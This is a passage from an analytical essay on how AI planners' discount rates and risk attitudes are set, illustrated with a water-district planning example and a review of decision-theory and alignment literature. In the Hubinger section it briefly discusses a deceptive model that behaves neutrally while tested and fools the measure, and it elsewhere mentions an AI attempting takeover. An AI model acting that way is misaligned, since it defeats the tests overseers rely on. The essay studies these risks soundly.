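
The training also removed nearly all of the preference for one position, which is useful whatever β the principal wants. Irrelevant options had less influence on the near-neutral model, whose index rose from 0.92 to 0.95, but more influence on the more risk-averse model, whose index fell to 0.80. Both models were tested on the same kind of portfolio question they had trained on, so the results are not evidence of similar precision in other kinds of decision.

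Forethought's proposal depends on risk aversion carrying over from low stakes to vast ones. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training at low stakes raised the share of cautious choices at vast stakes from 2% to about 70%. This large effect is better evidence for the proposal than any result from tests at stakes similar to those in training would be. Roughly three choices in ten were still incautious, however. That rate might be acceptable in an investment adviser, but a single incautious choice could be enough to lead an AI to attempt a takeover.

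Activation steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for a pattern in the internal activity of their small Qwen model that distinguishes short-term from long-term answers. They then added a multiple of this pattern to one of the model's layers as it generated text. Adding 50 times the pattern at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and subtracting it favoured short-term answers. In longer texts, the model's advice moved from dealing with emergencies to planning strategy. At 60 times the pattern, the writing got worse.

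The preference was easiest to read at layer 26, where a simple classifier identified it with 99% accuracy. Steering had only a weak effect there and worked best four to seven layers earlier. Reading a setting and changing it are therefore separate problems in a language model, whereas in a program both involve the same line of code. Steering makes long-term answers more likely, but nobody can yet use it to set a specific discount factor such as γ = 0.95. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried it on one small model and call their evidence suggestive.

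### From questionnaires to long tasks

An agent that works for hours is seldom given a question like the ones in these studies. It has to come up with the options itself and estimate what each might lead to. Its attitude to risk shows in whether it makes a backup before deleting files, and its discount rate shows in how long it keeps checking work that already looks finished. A model could choose safe portfolios every time and still skip the backup because its estimate left out the chance that the deletion might go wrong.

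The choices in a long task also add up. Suppose an agent takes a dangerous shortcut in 1% of its decisions, independently each time. A 50-item questionnaire would probably miss this, but the agent would take at least one such shortcut in 87% of tasks with 200 decisions.

Most of the tests also start afresh with each question. Sun and colleagues, for instance, cleared the model's memory between runs. In a real task, earlier results change what is at stake. Jarne Ornia and colleagues showed that an agent's boldness can depend on how much of its budget and time is left. If language-model agents respond to such incentives, a single measurement at the start of a conversation won't describe them near the end.

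Buchanan and Foster say they measure the preference a model has before it reasons, and leave open whether it lasts through many steps of deliberation. Their own small test and one by Rios-Sialer and colleagues both suggest that it often doesn't. Wang and colleagues noticed that reasoning models sometimes recommend different options for different circumstances, or never reach an answer. A forced choice between A and B can't record a conditional recommendation, though a council might find that response the most useful.

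Of these tests, the drone task is the closest to an agent's work, with up to 100 moves, a battery that runs down and a wind that the model has to infer. Its results were also the least orderly. Grok 4 was unusually bold, and Qwen3-Max's danger ratings for the same conditions had a spread of about half their average. These results give little reason to rely on attitudes measured in questionnaires to hold in longer work, though one task can't establish that they disappear.

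The district could get more relevant evidence by giving the agent the whole planning job many times and counting how often it recommends each plan. Between runs, the district could vary the order of the bids, the wording of the request and the amount of time left.

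## Attempts to construct a neutral default

A language model that is given no settings uses its own, so a council might prefer to give its planner fixed settings that nobody has reason to object to. The simplest candidates all favour somebody. Planning with no discount and no risk aversion leads to Gamble, and a random draw favours whoever submits the most bids. More elaborate designs make the settings part of the objective, act only where all reasonable settings agree, average over the settings, or try to serve different objectives equally well.

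### Writing the settings into the objective

A history is a complete record of what happens, such as the district's water deliveries in each of the 20 years. A principal who assigns a utility to every possible history has already decided how to weigh early deliveries against late ones and large amounts against small ones. The planner only has to pick the plan with the highest average utility.

The three water plans can lead to four histories. Suppose the council gives a utility of 0 to no water, 0.4 to 100 in year 1, 0.6 to 10 a year and 1 to 600 in year 12. Gamble then has an expected utility of 0.5, below Steady's 0.6, so the planner picks Steady. If the council had given Steady's history 0.45, the planner would have picked Gamble. These figures don't show how much of the council's choice comes from impatience and how much from dislike of risk, but the planner can pick a plan without that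 information.

In Bowling and colleagues' framework, the principal's preferences between gambles over histories determine whether the planner should maximise a discounted sum, a plain total or an average. If those preferences satisfy the framework's five axioms, an efficient algorithm can construct the rewards and the discount from them, so the engineer has no time preference left to choose.

Such a planner is nearly value-free, because it adds no value judgments about time and almost none about risk. But it still averages utility over possible histories, which suits only principals who accept the independence axiom. Someone who follows Buchak's rule or CVaR can rank gambles in ways that no average of utilities over histories can reproduce, so they would have to state preferences between whole gambles instead.

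This approach requires the principal to specify much more. If each year's delivery can take any of ten levels, there are 10²⁰ possible histories over 20 years. No council could assign a value to each one, so it would use a formula, perhaps one that multiplies each delivery by a power of 0.95, adds the results and takes the square root of the total. Whoever writes the formula chooses a discount factor and an attitude to risk. This is still an improvement, because a council can read and dispute a formula in its own objective more easily than a default in a software library. But residents who disagree about patience will also disagree about the formula, so it doesn't produce a consensus default.

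Two settings also remain part of the planner. If it can search only nine years ahead, it never reaches the end of a 20-year history and must estimate the utility of an unfinished one, which amounts to setting a terminal value. A principal who cares about the first few years will get better plans from it than one who cares about year 12. Steady and Gamble can also still tie, as they do if the council gives Steady's history a utility of 0.5.

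### Letting the environment carry the discount

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) puts the discount in a different place. The paper defines machine intelligence by how much reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, which requires a way to compare early and late rewards. In its example, one agent quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 per cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second 36, but the second takes the lead after 640 cycles.

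Although a discount factor would settle which agent is better, Legg and Hutter rejected it because they wanted a single definition of intelligence without a free parameter, and because every effective horizon is too short for some task. They also considered weighting the reward in cycle i by 1/i², which makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older. They chose the simpler condition that an environment's total reward must not exceed 1. This keeps the sum finite without a discount, and they suggest viewing the rewards as having "the temporal preference already factored in".

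The cap doesn't determine what that preference is. Suppose an engineer programs rewards for the district, where no year's delivery can exceed 600. Each unit of water in year t earns w(t)/600, and the total stays within the cap as long as the weights w(t) add up to no more than 1. The table shows two sets of weights that add up to exactly 1 over an endless future. (The scores leave out the division by 600.)

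| Weight of year t | Quick | Steady | Gamble | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 × 0.999ᵗ⁻¹ | 0.100 | 0.198 | 0.297 | Gamble |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | 50 | 9.5 | 1.9 | Quick |

The engineer has chosen the discount in both cases, even though the planner adds up rewards. The cap also rules out giving the same reward every year forever, so if the scheme never ends, water in later years must eventually count for less.

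This matters less for a definition of intelligence, which covers many environments with different patterns of reward, than for a water planner, which works in only one. In an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter acknowledge that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment and might belong to the agent. They left it in the environment because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum forever. In the district, somebody has to write the program that turns litres into rewards, and that person's interpretation determines the plan.

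Lattimore and Hutter point out that the approach allows far more complex preferences about time than a discount function can express. But without a discount that keeps the sum of rewards finite, their theorems require environments whose expected rewards eventually become small enough.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes researchers' attempt to turn the definition of universal intelligence into a practical test. They could not tell whether an arbitrary program would respect the definition's cap on total reward. Ordinary discounting would have let them end each trial once little reward remained, but it gives the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has probably learned the most. They instead left rewards undiscounted and fixed the length of each trial, so somebody must set the test's horizon.

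### Acting only where the settings agree

An engineer could avoid picking a single discount factor by choosing a range and acting only on comparisons that hold throughout it. Suppose the range runs from γ = 0.9 to γ = 1 and includes both a risk-neutral planner and a risk-averse one that takes the square root of the discounted total. The table shows certainty equivalents at the ends of the range.

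| Discount factor | Risk attitude | Quick | Steady | Gamble | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Neutral | 100 | 87.8 | 94.1 | Quick |
| 1 | Neutral | 100 | 200 | 300 | Gamble |
| 0.9 | Averse | 100 | 87.8 | 47.1 | Quick |
| 1 | Averse | 100 | 200 | 150 | Steady |

The rule gives no answer because no pair of plans keeps the same order in all four rows. Quick ranks above both other plans in the first row and below both in the second, while Steady ranks below Gamble in the second row and above it in the fourth.

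Doing nothing until the settings agree is also a choice, and it leaves the district without water, the one result that ranks last under all four settings. The planner could instead pick any plan that no other plan beats in every row, but all three plans qualify, so the choice would depend on the tie-breaking rule.

Requiring agreement among the settings also favors whichever plan is already in place, regardless of its merits. Steady comes out ahead under some settings and Gamble under others, so the planner would not switch to Gamble if Steady's pumps were already running, or to Steady if the previous council had signed a contract for Gamble.

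The answer depends heavily on which settings count as reasonable. If the range starts at γ = 0.95, Steady beats Quick throughout, so the planner can discard Quick, but it still can't choose between Steady and Gamble. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a principal with γ = 0.9 is unreasonable or merely impatient, and that judgment determines whether Quick stays on the list.

Stochastic dominance is a stronger version of the rule because it doesn't require a list of reasonable risk attitudes. One plan dominates another if, for every amount of water x, it has at least as high a chance of delivering x or more, and a higher chance for some x. Every planner that maximises expected utility and prefers more water to less will rank the dominant plan at least as high.

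If each plan has 100 equally likely futures, sorted from driest to wettest, one plan dominates another when its driest future has at least as much water as the other's driest, its second driest at least as much as the other's second driest, and so on. Any utility that rises with the amount of water is then at least as high at every position in the list, and so is its average. CVaR averages the driest futures, and Buchak's rule gives each position a weight that doesn't depend on the amounts. Planners using either rule therefore also rank the dominant plan at least as high, even though they violate the independence axiom.

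If all the principals are risk-averse, a weaker condition is enough. One plan has second-order dominance over another if its average shortfall from a target is no greater for every possible target. Every risk-averse planner that maximises expected utility then ranks the first plan at least as high as the second. A version of Steady that delivered 15 a year would pass this test against Gamble. The actual Steady fails because it falls 400 short of a target of 600, while Gamble falls short by 300 on average.

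A similar test applies to time. If one plan's running total never falls below another's, every planner with a γ between 0 and 1 ranks it at least as high, because moving water to an earlier year or adding more never lowers the score. Quick is ahead of Steady for nine years and behind from year 11, so neither plan passes.

Dominance can at least be used to discard bad bids, such as a version of Gamble with a 40% chance of success or a version of Quick that delivers 90. It is a good candidate for a consensus default because most people will accept the results. But even the time test relies on earlier water being at least as valuable as later water, and residents may value later water more if their wells are drying up.

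Dominance also fails to rank some plans that nearly everyone would rank the same way. A plan with a 99.9999% chance of delivering 10,000, and otherwise nothing, doesn't dominate a plan that is sure to deliver 1, so a planner that acted only on dominance could not choose the first plan over the second.

### Averaging over discount rates

A planner that must act when the settings disagree could take their average. Weitzman argued for averaging the weights that different discount rates give to each date. The table does this for rates of 1% and 7% a year, counting both equally. The effective rate at each date is the constant yearly rate that would produce the average weight.

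| Delay | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 3.9% |
| 10 years | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5% |
| 50 years | 0.608 | 0.034 | 0.321 | 2.3% |
| 100 years | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7% |
| 200 years | 0.137 | 0.000001 | 0.068 | 1.4% |

If a planner takes an equal average of the weights that discount rates of 1% and 7% give to a future result, the effective rate starts near the midpoint and falls towards 1% as the horizon lengthens. For a result a century away, the 1% rate accounts for 99.7% of the total weight. Someone who favours 7% therefore has an equal say about next year but almost none about the next century.

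Changing the weights on the two rates only delays the effective rate's fall toward the lower one. If the 1% rate gets a hundredth of the weight, the effective rate is 5.5% after a century but 1.9% after five centuries. If a zero rate is added with a tenth of the weight, every outcome keeps at least a tenth of its undiscounted value, however distant it is, and sums over an endless future can again be infinite. For the far future, whether a very low rate is included therefore matters more than how much weight it gets.

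The planner must also choose what to average. Averaging the two rates themselves gives 4%, which gives a result a century away a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.185. The economist Christian Gollier noticed that averaging what a dollar invested today will grow to produces the opposite pattern from Weitzman's. In this example, the effective rate over a century would be 6.3%, and it would keep rising towards 7% over longer periods. He and Weitzman later reconciled the two calculations by accounting for how people adjust their consumption, and concluded that the long-run rate falls towards the lowest one.

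Their discussion was about uncertain returns on capital. If 1% and 7% are forecasts of investment returns, we can eventually compare them with actual returns, and averaging them is a normal way to handle the uncertainty until then. But if they express two views about how much future people matter, no later observation will show which is right. The average is then a compromise between the people who hold those views, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each side.

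### Averaging over risk attitudes as well

Scores from planners with different risk attitudes have no common unit, so averaging them requires a further choice. The next table applies three reasonable methods to the four settings from the unanimity test, weighting the settings equally.

| Method | Quick | Steady | Gamble | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the certainty equivalents | 100 | 143.9 | 147.8 | Gamble |
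| Give the best plan in each setting a score of 1, scale the others to match, then average | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.79 | Steady |
| Give each setting one vote | 2 | 1 | 1 | Quick |

Each method picks a different plan. Averaging certainty equivalents gives more influence to the undiscounted settings, because their amounts are larger. Scaling removes that advantage, and voting ignores how far the top plan under each setting beats the others. The result also depends on how the range is divided. Adding γ = 0.95 with both risk attitudes would give Steady and Gamble one more vote each, producing a three-way tie.

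### Averages that change their own plans

An average of several exponential discounts is not exponential, so a planner that recalculates it every year can abandon its plans. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that values both work and play. Each step of play is worth 0.5, discounted at γ = 0.5, and each step of work is worth 0.3, discounted at γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two scores.

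| Plan | Total value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays once, intending to work from the next step on. At the next step it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It never starts work, so it ends up with the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no simple combination avoids the problem. He requires the individual and combined preferences to satisfy the standard axioms for gambles and to be time-consistent. He also requires the combined preferences to rank two options equally whenever every individual is indifferent between them. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined score must be a weighted sum of the individual scores, with fixed weights.

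The rest of the proof uses options that one person values equally and the other does not. Only the second person's preference affects the combined score for these options, so the combined discount must equal that person's. For other options the roles are reversed, and the combined discount must equal the first person's. Both can be true only if the two people discount at the same rate.

The solution is to let the weights depend on what has already happened. After each step, the planner multiplies the weight of each person or objective by that person's or objective's discount factor. Once the agent has played, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing again before working would then be worth 2.68 and working immediately would be worth 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned. The engineer has to store only one extra number for each objective.

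This makes the planner consistent by transferring influence to the most patient party. If two residents with discount rates of 1% and 7% start with equal weights, the patient one has 18 times as much weight after 50 years and about 320 times as much after a century. This shift happens without any evidence that the patient resident was right. The similar shift produced by uncertainty about a hazard was better justified, because each year of survival was evidence of a lower hazard.

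The overall discount factor still has to be chosen. Pitis suggests options such as using the highest individual factor or scaling the weights so that they always add up to 1, but calls the choice "a normative question" and warns against accepting a solution just because it seems to work.

He also objects to complete consistency, because it lets the first planner's preferences decide everything that follows. One alternative, which he calls historical discounting, mixes the inherited weights with current preferences at every step. A parameter η sets how much the inherited weights count, so η = 1 gives the first planner permanent control and η = 0 gives it none after the first step.

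In his test, the agent's preferences change over ten steps until it likes playing once in a while. With η = 1 it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first planner's standard. With η = 0.98 it plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every ten steps, which is worth 3.198. The first planner loses almost nothing because it heavily discounts everything after the first 50 steps. A more patient first planner would lose more from this compromise. At η = 0.5 the value falls to 2.932, so the engineer again has to decide how much say earlier and later people should have.

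### Measuring whether a planner is even-handed

Instead of proposing settings, Hubinger devised a way to measure how even-handed any given planner is. His 2019 post *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* adapts a measure from research on side effects called Attainable Utility Preservation, which penalises an action according to how much, on average, it changes an agent's ability to pursue other objectives. Hubinger replaces the average with the standard deviation, a measure of spread:

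neutrality(f, Y) = standard deviation of V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) over all objectives y in Y

Y is a set of objectives, and f(y) is the plan that the planner returns for objective y. V_y is a plan's expected future discounted utility, measured by objective y. The difference between V_y for f(y) and V_y for doing nothing (no-op) is how much the planner improves on doing nothing for that objective. If this improvement is the same for every objective in Y, the score is 0.

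Suppose one principal cares only about water in year 1 and another only about water in year 12, and a good plan can give either of them 100.

| Planner | How the tester judges gains | Year-1 objective | Year-12 objective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year horizon | No discount | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 20-year horizon | No discount | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 20-year horizon | γ = 0.9 | 100 | 31.4 | 34.3 |

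The measure correctly detects that the 10-year planner neglects the second principal. But it also makes the 20-year planner look biased whenever the tester discounts the gains, even though that planner gives both principals everything they could get. If the tester uses γ = 0.9, a planner could get a perfect score of 0 by giving the first principal only 31.4. A planner that helped nobody would also score 0, so the measure is useful only alongside some test of how good the plans are.

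The tester must also choose a risk attitude and units. V_y is an expected value, so if utility is proportional to water, a 50% chance of 200 litres counts the same as a certain 100 litres. If one objective counts litres and the other thousands of litres, the first will appear to gain a thousand times as much from the same amount of water. Hubinger assumes in a footnote that someone has already made the units comparable.

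One way to do that is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible for that objective. In the example, this would remove the effect of the discount, because the year-12 principal would get 31.4 out of a possible 31.4. It would not help with an objective that values water in several years, because the discount can change which plan is best for that objective. It also treats a principal who could gain a little as equal to one who could gain a lot, which not everyone would consider fair.

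### Objections and Hubinger's replies

Hubinger's first version took the absolute value of each gain, so a planner that raised one objective by 100 and lowered another by 100 would have scored a perfect 0. Hubinger wanted a planner to help or hurt all values equally, so he removed the absolute value after Alex Turner, who developed Attainable Utility Preservation, pointed out that it didn't belong there.

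Another objection concerned objectives that no planner can advance. If the set includes making paperclips and building perpetual motion machines, every competent planner will score badly because it can advance only the first. With gains of 100 and 0, the score is 50, the same as for the short-sighted water planner. The commenter thought rescaling the gains might help but wasn't sure how. Dividing each objective's gain by its largest possible gain wouldn't work, since the largest possible gain for perpetual motion is zero.

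A third commenter worried that a deceptive model, one that only pretends to share its developers' goals, might behave neutrally during the test. Hubinger replied that the measure applies to the algorithm inside the model, not to its output. He conceded that a model that cares about what happens after the test could still fool it, and said that this is why some guarantee of myopia is important. Such a guarantee needn't stop the planner from considering year 12, because a model can be indifferent to its own future influence and still write long-term plans. But someone would have to check separately how far ahead the model cares about its own influence.

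Others doubted that anyone could cleanly separate a planner from its objective, or that a planner could be neutral independently of its environment. The example of the two water principals supports the second doubt. If all the available plans delivered their water within ten years, a 10-year planner would serve every objective as well as a 20-year one. Hubinger agreed that some procedures work better for some values than others, though he didn't think the problem was "that bad". He thought engineers should avoid procedures that systematically favour some values, such as training that rewards simple stand-ins for what people really want.

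One commenter asked why people couldn't tell an AI not to push too hard on the values it understands until it has worked out the rest. This might work if the AI knew what it was missing. But holding back has a downside for people who care about the well-understood values, and somebody would have to decide how long they should wait.

The discussion also showed that the "strategy-stealing assumption", which had motivated the measure, had two meanings. One is that an AI can copy any strategy that other agents use to gain influence. The other, which Hubinger mostly had in mind, is that copies of a single AI working for different values would serve them all equally well. The two coincide if most advanced AI systems are similar, as he expected them to be. A summary of his clarifications describes the formula as a starting point. He listed several remaining problems, including the need for a set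 that contains all the values people care about.

### Counting how hard the planner searched

In December 2020, Hubinger's *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* proposed a measure that compares how strongly a planner optimises for each objective instead of how much each objective gains. It builds on Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of optimisation strength, which is based on the share of all possible actions that would be at least as good as the one the planner chose.

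To apply this to a whole system, Hubinger uses a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best fraction q of a list of options. If the planner does as well as a random pick from the best eighth, it has three bits of optimisation power, because halving the list three times leaves an eighth. In general, it has −log₂ q bits. (Hubinger defines q as the smallest fraction that does at least as well as the planner, but it has to be the largest, because smaller fractions do better.) An even-handed planner has nearly the same number of bits for every objective.

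Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely water plans and each principal has a single favourite. A 20-year planner finds both favourites and has ten bits for each principal, so the spread is 0. Judging the gains at γ = 0.9 doesn't change this, because it shrinks all of the year-12 principal's gains by the same proportion and keeps their order. If a 10-year planner picks at random for the year-12 principal, it has no bits for that principal and ten for the other, so the spread is 5.

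This is an improvement because a difficult objective no longer makes a good planner look biased. But an impossible objective, such as perpetual motion, still has no meaningful score because all options are equally useless for it. Hubinger can rule out such cases only by requiring that a more selective quantiliser always does better.

For an objective that values water in many years, the tester still needs a discount to rank the plans. The comparison with the quantiliser also uses expected reward. The number of bits depends on how the tester counts options. If contractors add 1,024 copies of the year-1 principal's favourite plan to the original list, more than half of the options are at least as good for that principal as the planner's choice, and ten bits become less than one. The planner hasn't changed, but it now looks biased towards the year-12 principal, for whom it has about eleven bits.

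Hubinger would give simpler policies more weight. A commenter objected that a policy with trillions of pages of code would then count as simple if somebody in a very simple universe had written it down in a prominent place. Another wanted to correct for the complexity of the objective. Otherwise, an algorithm that works equally well for every objective might appear uneven just because its code has to describe the objective. Hubinger agreed, though a third commenter questioned whether such an algorithm should pass if somebody had to rewrite it for each new objective.

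Which objectives the test should include is also unsettled. Hubinger suggests including the values that people might want AI systems to pursue. His example is an AI that follows the instructions of Google's chief executive but is much better at making money for the company than at improving the world. Competition might force the chief executive to keep using it. A test that included only commercial objectives would not detect this imbalance. In the district, the 10-year planner would get a perfect score if the test included only the year-1 principal.

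## Who should set the parameters

An engineer could have the planner adopt its principal's attitudes instead of looking for settings that suit everyone. A council's planner, for example, would be as impatient or as cautious as the council. There is a fair case for calling such a planner value-free, because it adds no attitudes of its own. But somebody still has to decide whose attitudes it copies, how to find out what they are, and whether some are too reckless to copy.

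The principal can't settle all these parameters in the instructions. Buchanan and Foster point out that nobody can state their preferences in advance for every unforeseen decision a language model will make for them. They cite a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra as evidence that this gap has consequences.

### Proxies and off-the-shelf tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024), which OpenAI funded, describes two models for AI agents that act on a user's behalf. A proxy copies the user's attitude to risk and tries to act as the user would. With off-the-shelf tools, developers choose and describe each tool's attitude to risk, and the user picks a tool from a menu.

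In one example, Nate and Kate agree about how good two restaurants are and how likely they are to get a table at each. Nate takes his chance on the better one, while Kate picks the one sure to have room. A proxy would therefore book a different restaurant for each of them.

The case for a proxy is strongest if people care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's savings on a wild bet, which earns slightly more than a safe investment would have. The client has lost something only if they care about not gambling with their savings, as well as about money. Proxies also suit work in which the agent speaks for the user, such as sending emails in their name.

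The case for a tool over a proxy tuned to one person is that an attitude to risk is only a means of getting what one wants, and may be a poor one. People who choose the safest option for every investment will very probably retire with less. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a menu from the brokerage firm Charles Schwab with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio grows from $10,000 to $389,519, with a largest loss of 14.0%, and an aggressive one grows to $892,028, with a largest loss of 44.4%. Savers can choose between these without knowing what a utility curve is. Tools that many people use also build up a track record, which such a proxy can't have.

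Developers have duties under both models. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a developer who knows a product takes excessive risks and does nothing is reckless, while one who never tested it is negligent. They want developers to test agents with different attitudes to risk, publish the results, say who is responsible for what, and rule out some attitudes. An investment assistant that puts a client's savings into lottery tickets is one candidate for exclusion. They admit that such limits may be paternalistic, and they give no general threshold for recklessness because it depends on the stakes and the kind of decision. Copying the user's attitude to risk might reduce the developer's legal liability, but the developer would still be responsible for building something that helps reckless people take bigger risks.

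### Finding out what a person's attitude is

Economists often measure attitudes to risk by asking people to choose between pairs of lotteries. In a well-known version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, each of ten rows offers a choice between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher amount rises from one in ten in the first row to certainty in the last. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery in the first four rows and then switches. Depending on the conditions, 56–81% of participants picked the safer lottery more than four times.

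Answers to risk questionnaires are poor evidence of what people do elsewhere. Holt and Laury's participants were more cautious with real money than with imaginary payoffs, and higher stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. Estimates of risk aversion also vary with the method, the size of the payoffs, and whether the question describes results as gains or losses. Different methods even rank people differently, so the more cautious of two people on one test may be the less cautious on another. A proxy trained on such answers would partly learn the effects of how the questions were asked.

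Asking people about themselves works better, according to the evidence that Clatterbuck and colleagues review. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues found that a question about how willing people are to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude. The answers also predicted choices in experiments with real payoffs, as did facts such as whether people smoked and how many traffic offences they had committed. Attitudes in different areas of life, such as driving, health and money, had correlations of about 0.5, and a single underlying trait accounted for about 60% of the variation. A councillor who takes risks when driving may therefore still be careful with the water supply.

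Records of past decisions are useful too, especially if they concern the kind of choice the agent will make. A trading app records what its user bought and what else was available that day, but not which alternatives the user considered, so an agent could mistake an oversight for a preference.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest sorting users into five broad classes of risk attitude by their answer on a scale from 0 to 10, then giving each class a ready-made agent. For an international flight, the agent would send users in the most cautious class to the airport six hours early, those in the average class three hours early and those in the boldest class one hour early. Each agent could adjust to its user's choices in one area without applying what it learned to others. Clatterbuck and colleagues predict that this would work better than learning each user's attitude from scratch,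 but they have no trial to confirm it.

The proposal turns the proxy into something close to a menu. It would probably prevent large mismatches, but it can't decide close cases. For example, with power utility and no discount, the district's planner switches from Steady to Gamble at b = 0.63, and a council's rating of itself as 5 out of 10 doesn't show whether its b is above or below that value.

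### Attitudes that people would disown

Even if preferences could be measured perfectly, someone would still have to choose which ones to measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish the preferences people state, those that best explain their behaviour, and the deep preferences that would best fit their values. For example, a council might say it cares about the district's grandchildren, yet put off pipe repairs every year and regret the delay whenever it thinks about it. Deep preferences may be the best target, but they are the hardest to find. Clatterbuck and colleagues set them aside and suggest that where deep preferences conflict with the other two kinds, developers should impose limits that don't come from the user. Those limits would bring back the developer's own values, which copying the user's preferences was supposed to keep out.

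Impatience is sometimes easier to deal with, because people's own choices can show that they reject it. The hyperbolic council described earlier preferred Gamble when the scheme was ten years away but Quick when it was about to start. If it also regrets Quick afterwards, the planner has good reason to hold it to its original preference for Gamble, and nobody else has to decide how patient a council should be.

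A council that steadily discounts at γ = 0.9 gives no such evidence. The planner could instead explain that under this setting the district would get 100 in year 1 and give up an even chance of 600 in year 12. If the council understands this and still wants Quick, anyone who calls its impatience a mistake is only disagreeing with it. That is a good reason to copy the setting when the council members bear the loss themselves, but a much weaker one when they are using other people's water.

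A cautious person can also have two conflicting attitudes to risk. A client may want every investment to be safe and also want to be sure of a comfortable retirement, although safe investments make that retirement less likely. An adviser who promises to follow the client's attitude to risk still has to decide which one to follow.

### Taking risks for other people

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma discusses systems such as self-driving cars, trading agents and nursebots, which make decisions without constant human input but aren't morally responsible for them. They act as proxies for people, but it is often unclear which people. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem.

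Clatterbuck and colleagues borrow three views from Thoma about how to take risks for somebody else. One is to defer to that person's attitude to risk. Another is to adopt a particular attitude, such as risk neutrality or great caution, whatever the person thinks. The most permissive view allows any reasonable attitude, including the decision maker's own.

Buchak argues that if we know someone's attitude to risk, we should use it when choosing for them, and otherwise we should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. She gives the example of a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without repairing the seatbelts, but doesn't need it to make the repair and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk.

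Clatterbuck and colleagues object that too much caution can also harm people, by denying them a chance at something good. Treating a loss as worse than a missed gain of the same size is already risk-averse, so defending the default this way presupposes risk aversion. The objection seems right about investments and water. The seatbelt example is persuasive because an injury is so much worse than a delay, and even a risk-neutral driver would probably fix the belts. By contrast, choosing Steady over Gamble gives the district 100,000 fewer litres on average, and a resident could reasonably complain about that.

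Like the ministry with 100 districts, a developer sees many results together and may be tempted by risk neutrality. Suppose an AI adviser has 1,000 clients and can place one bet for each. Each bet wins $1,000 if a separate coin toss lands heads and loses $750 if it lands tails.

- Each client gains $125 on average but has a 50% chance of losing $750. (Clatterbuck and colleagues, who use this bet, mistakenly put the average at $250.)
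- All the clients together gain $125,000 on average. Each result is $875 above or below its own average, so the standard deviation of the total is $875 × √1,000, or about $27,700.
- The total is negative only if 428 or fewer tosses come up heads, which has a probability of about 3 in a million.

The developer can be almost certain that its clients will make money as a group, and almost as certain that around 500 of them will lose $750. If the clients agreed beforehand to share the winnings, each would receive about $125, and even a cautious client should be glad to take part. Without such an agreement, each client still risks losing $750, and a client who would have refused that bet has no reason to be reassured by the group's almost certain gain.

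How the designer frames the decision therefore affects which choice looks best. In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), an article for the London School of Economics, Thoma points out that a designer can look for the set of driving styles that is safest when all self-driving cars interact. A designer who takes one passenger's point of view has to treat the other cars' behaviour as fixed. These two views differ partly because each car affects the others, but they also lead to different choices about the clients' coin tosses, which don't affect each other.

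Expected utility theory doesn't settle which view to take. In the abstract of the Global Priorities Institute talk *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma says that people tend to have inconsistent attitudes to small and large gambles. This is irrational under the theory, which doesn't identify which attitude should change. With exponential utility, for example, someone who turns down the coin toss must have an α of at least 0.00033 per dollar, so they should also refuse any even bet that could lose them $2,100, even if the prize were a billion dollars. Few people would refuse that billion-dollar bet. A designer who wants a consistent agent must therefore make it either bolder than many users about small bets or far more cautious than they are about large ones.

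### People who are not the principal

A planner that copies the council perfectly may still treat other people badly. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) counts people as at ethical risk from an AI system if they depend on somebody else's decisions about its characteristics. The discount factor is one such characteristic. At γ = 0.9, the council's planner picks Quick, and anyone who moves to the district in year 2 gets nothing from the plan.

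Clatterbuck and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's condition that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, since drivers endanger one another and all get to use the roads. Later generations bear risks from us and can't impose any in return, but they may still benefit if each generation leaves the next better off. The council could meet Hansson's condition by saving part of Quick's water or investing in new wells, but choosing Quick sincerely would not be enough.

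Copying also gives no guidance about the attitudes of people who aren't born yet. Buchak's default would protect them from Gamble's even chance of no water, but it covers only risk, not how much weight their water should get. The council's impatience about its own water can't determine that weight, for the reason Broome gave in the debate about social discount rates.

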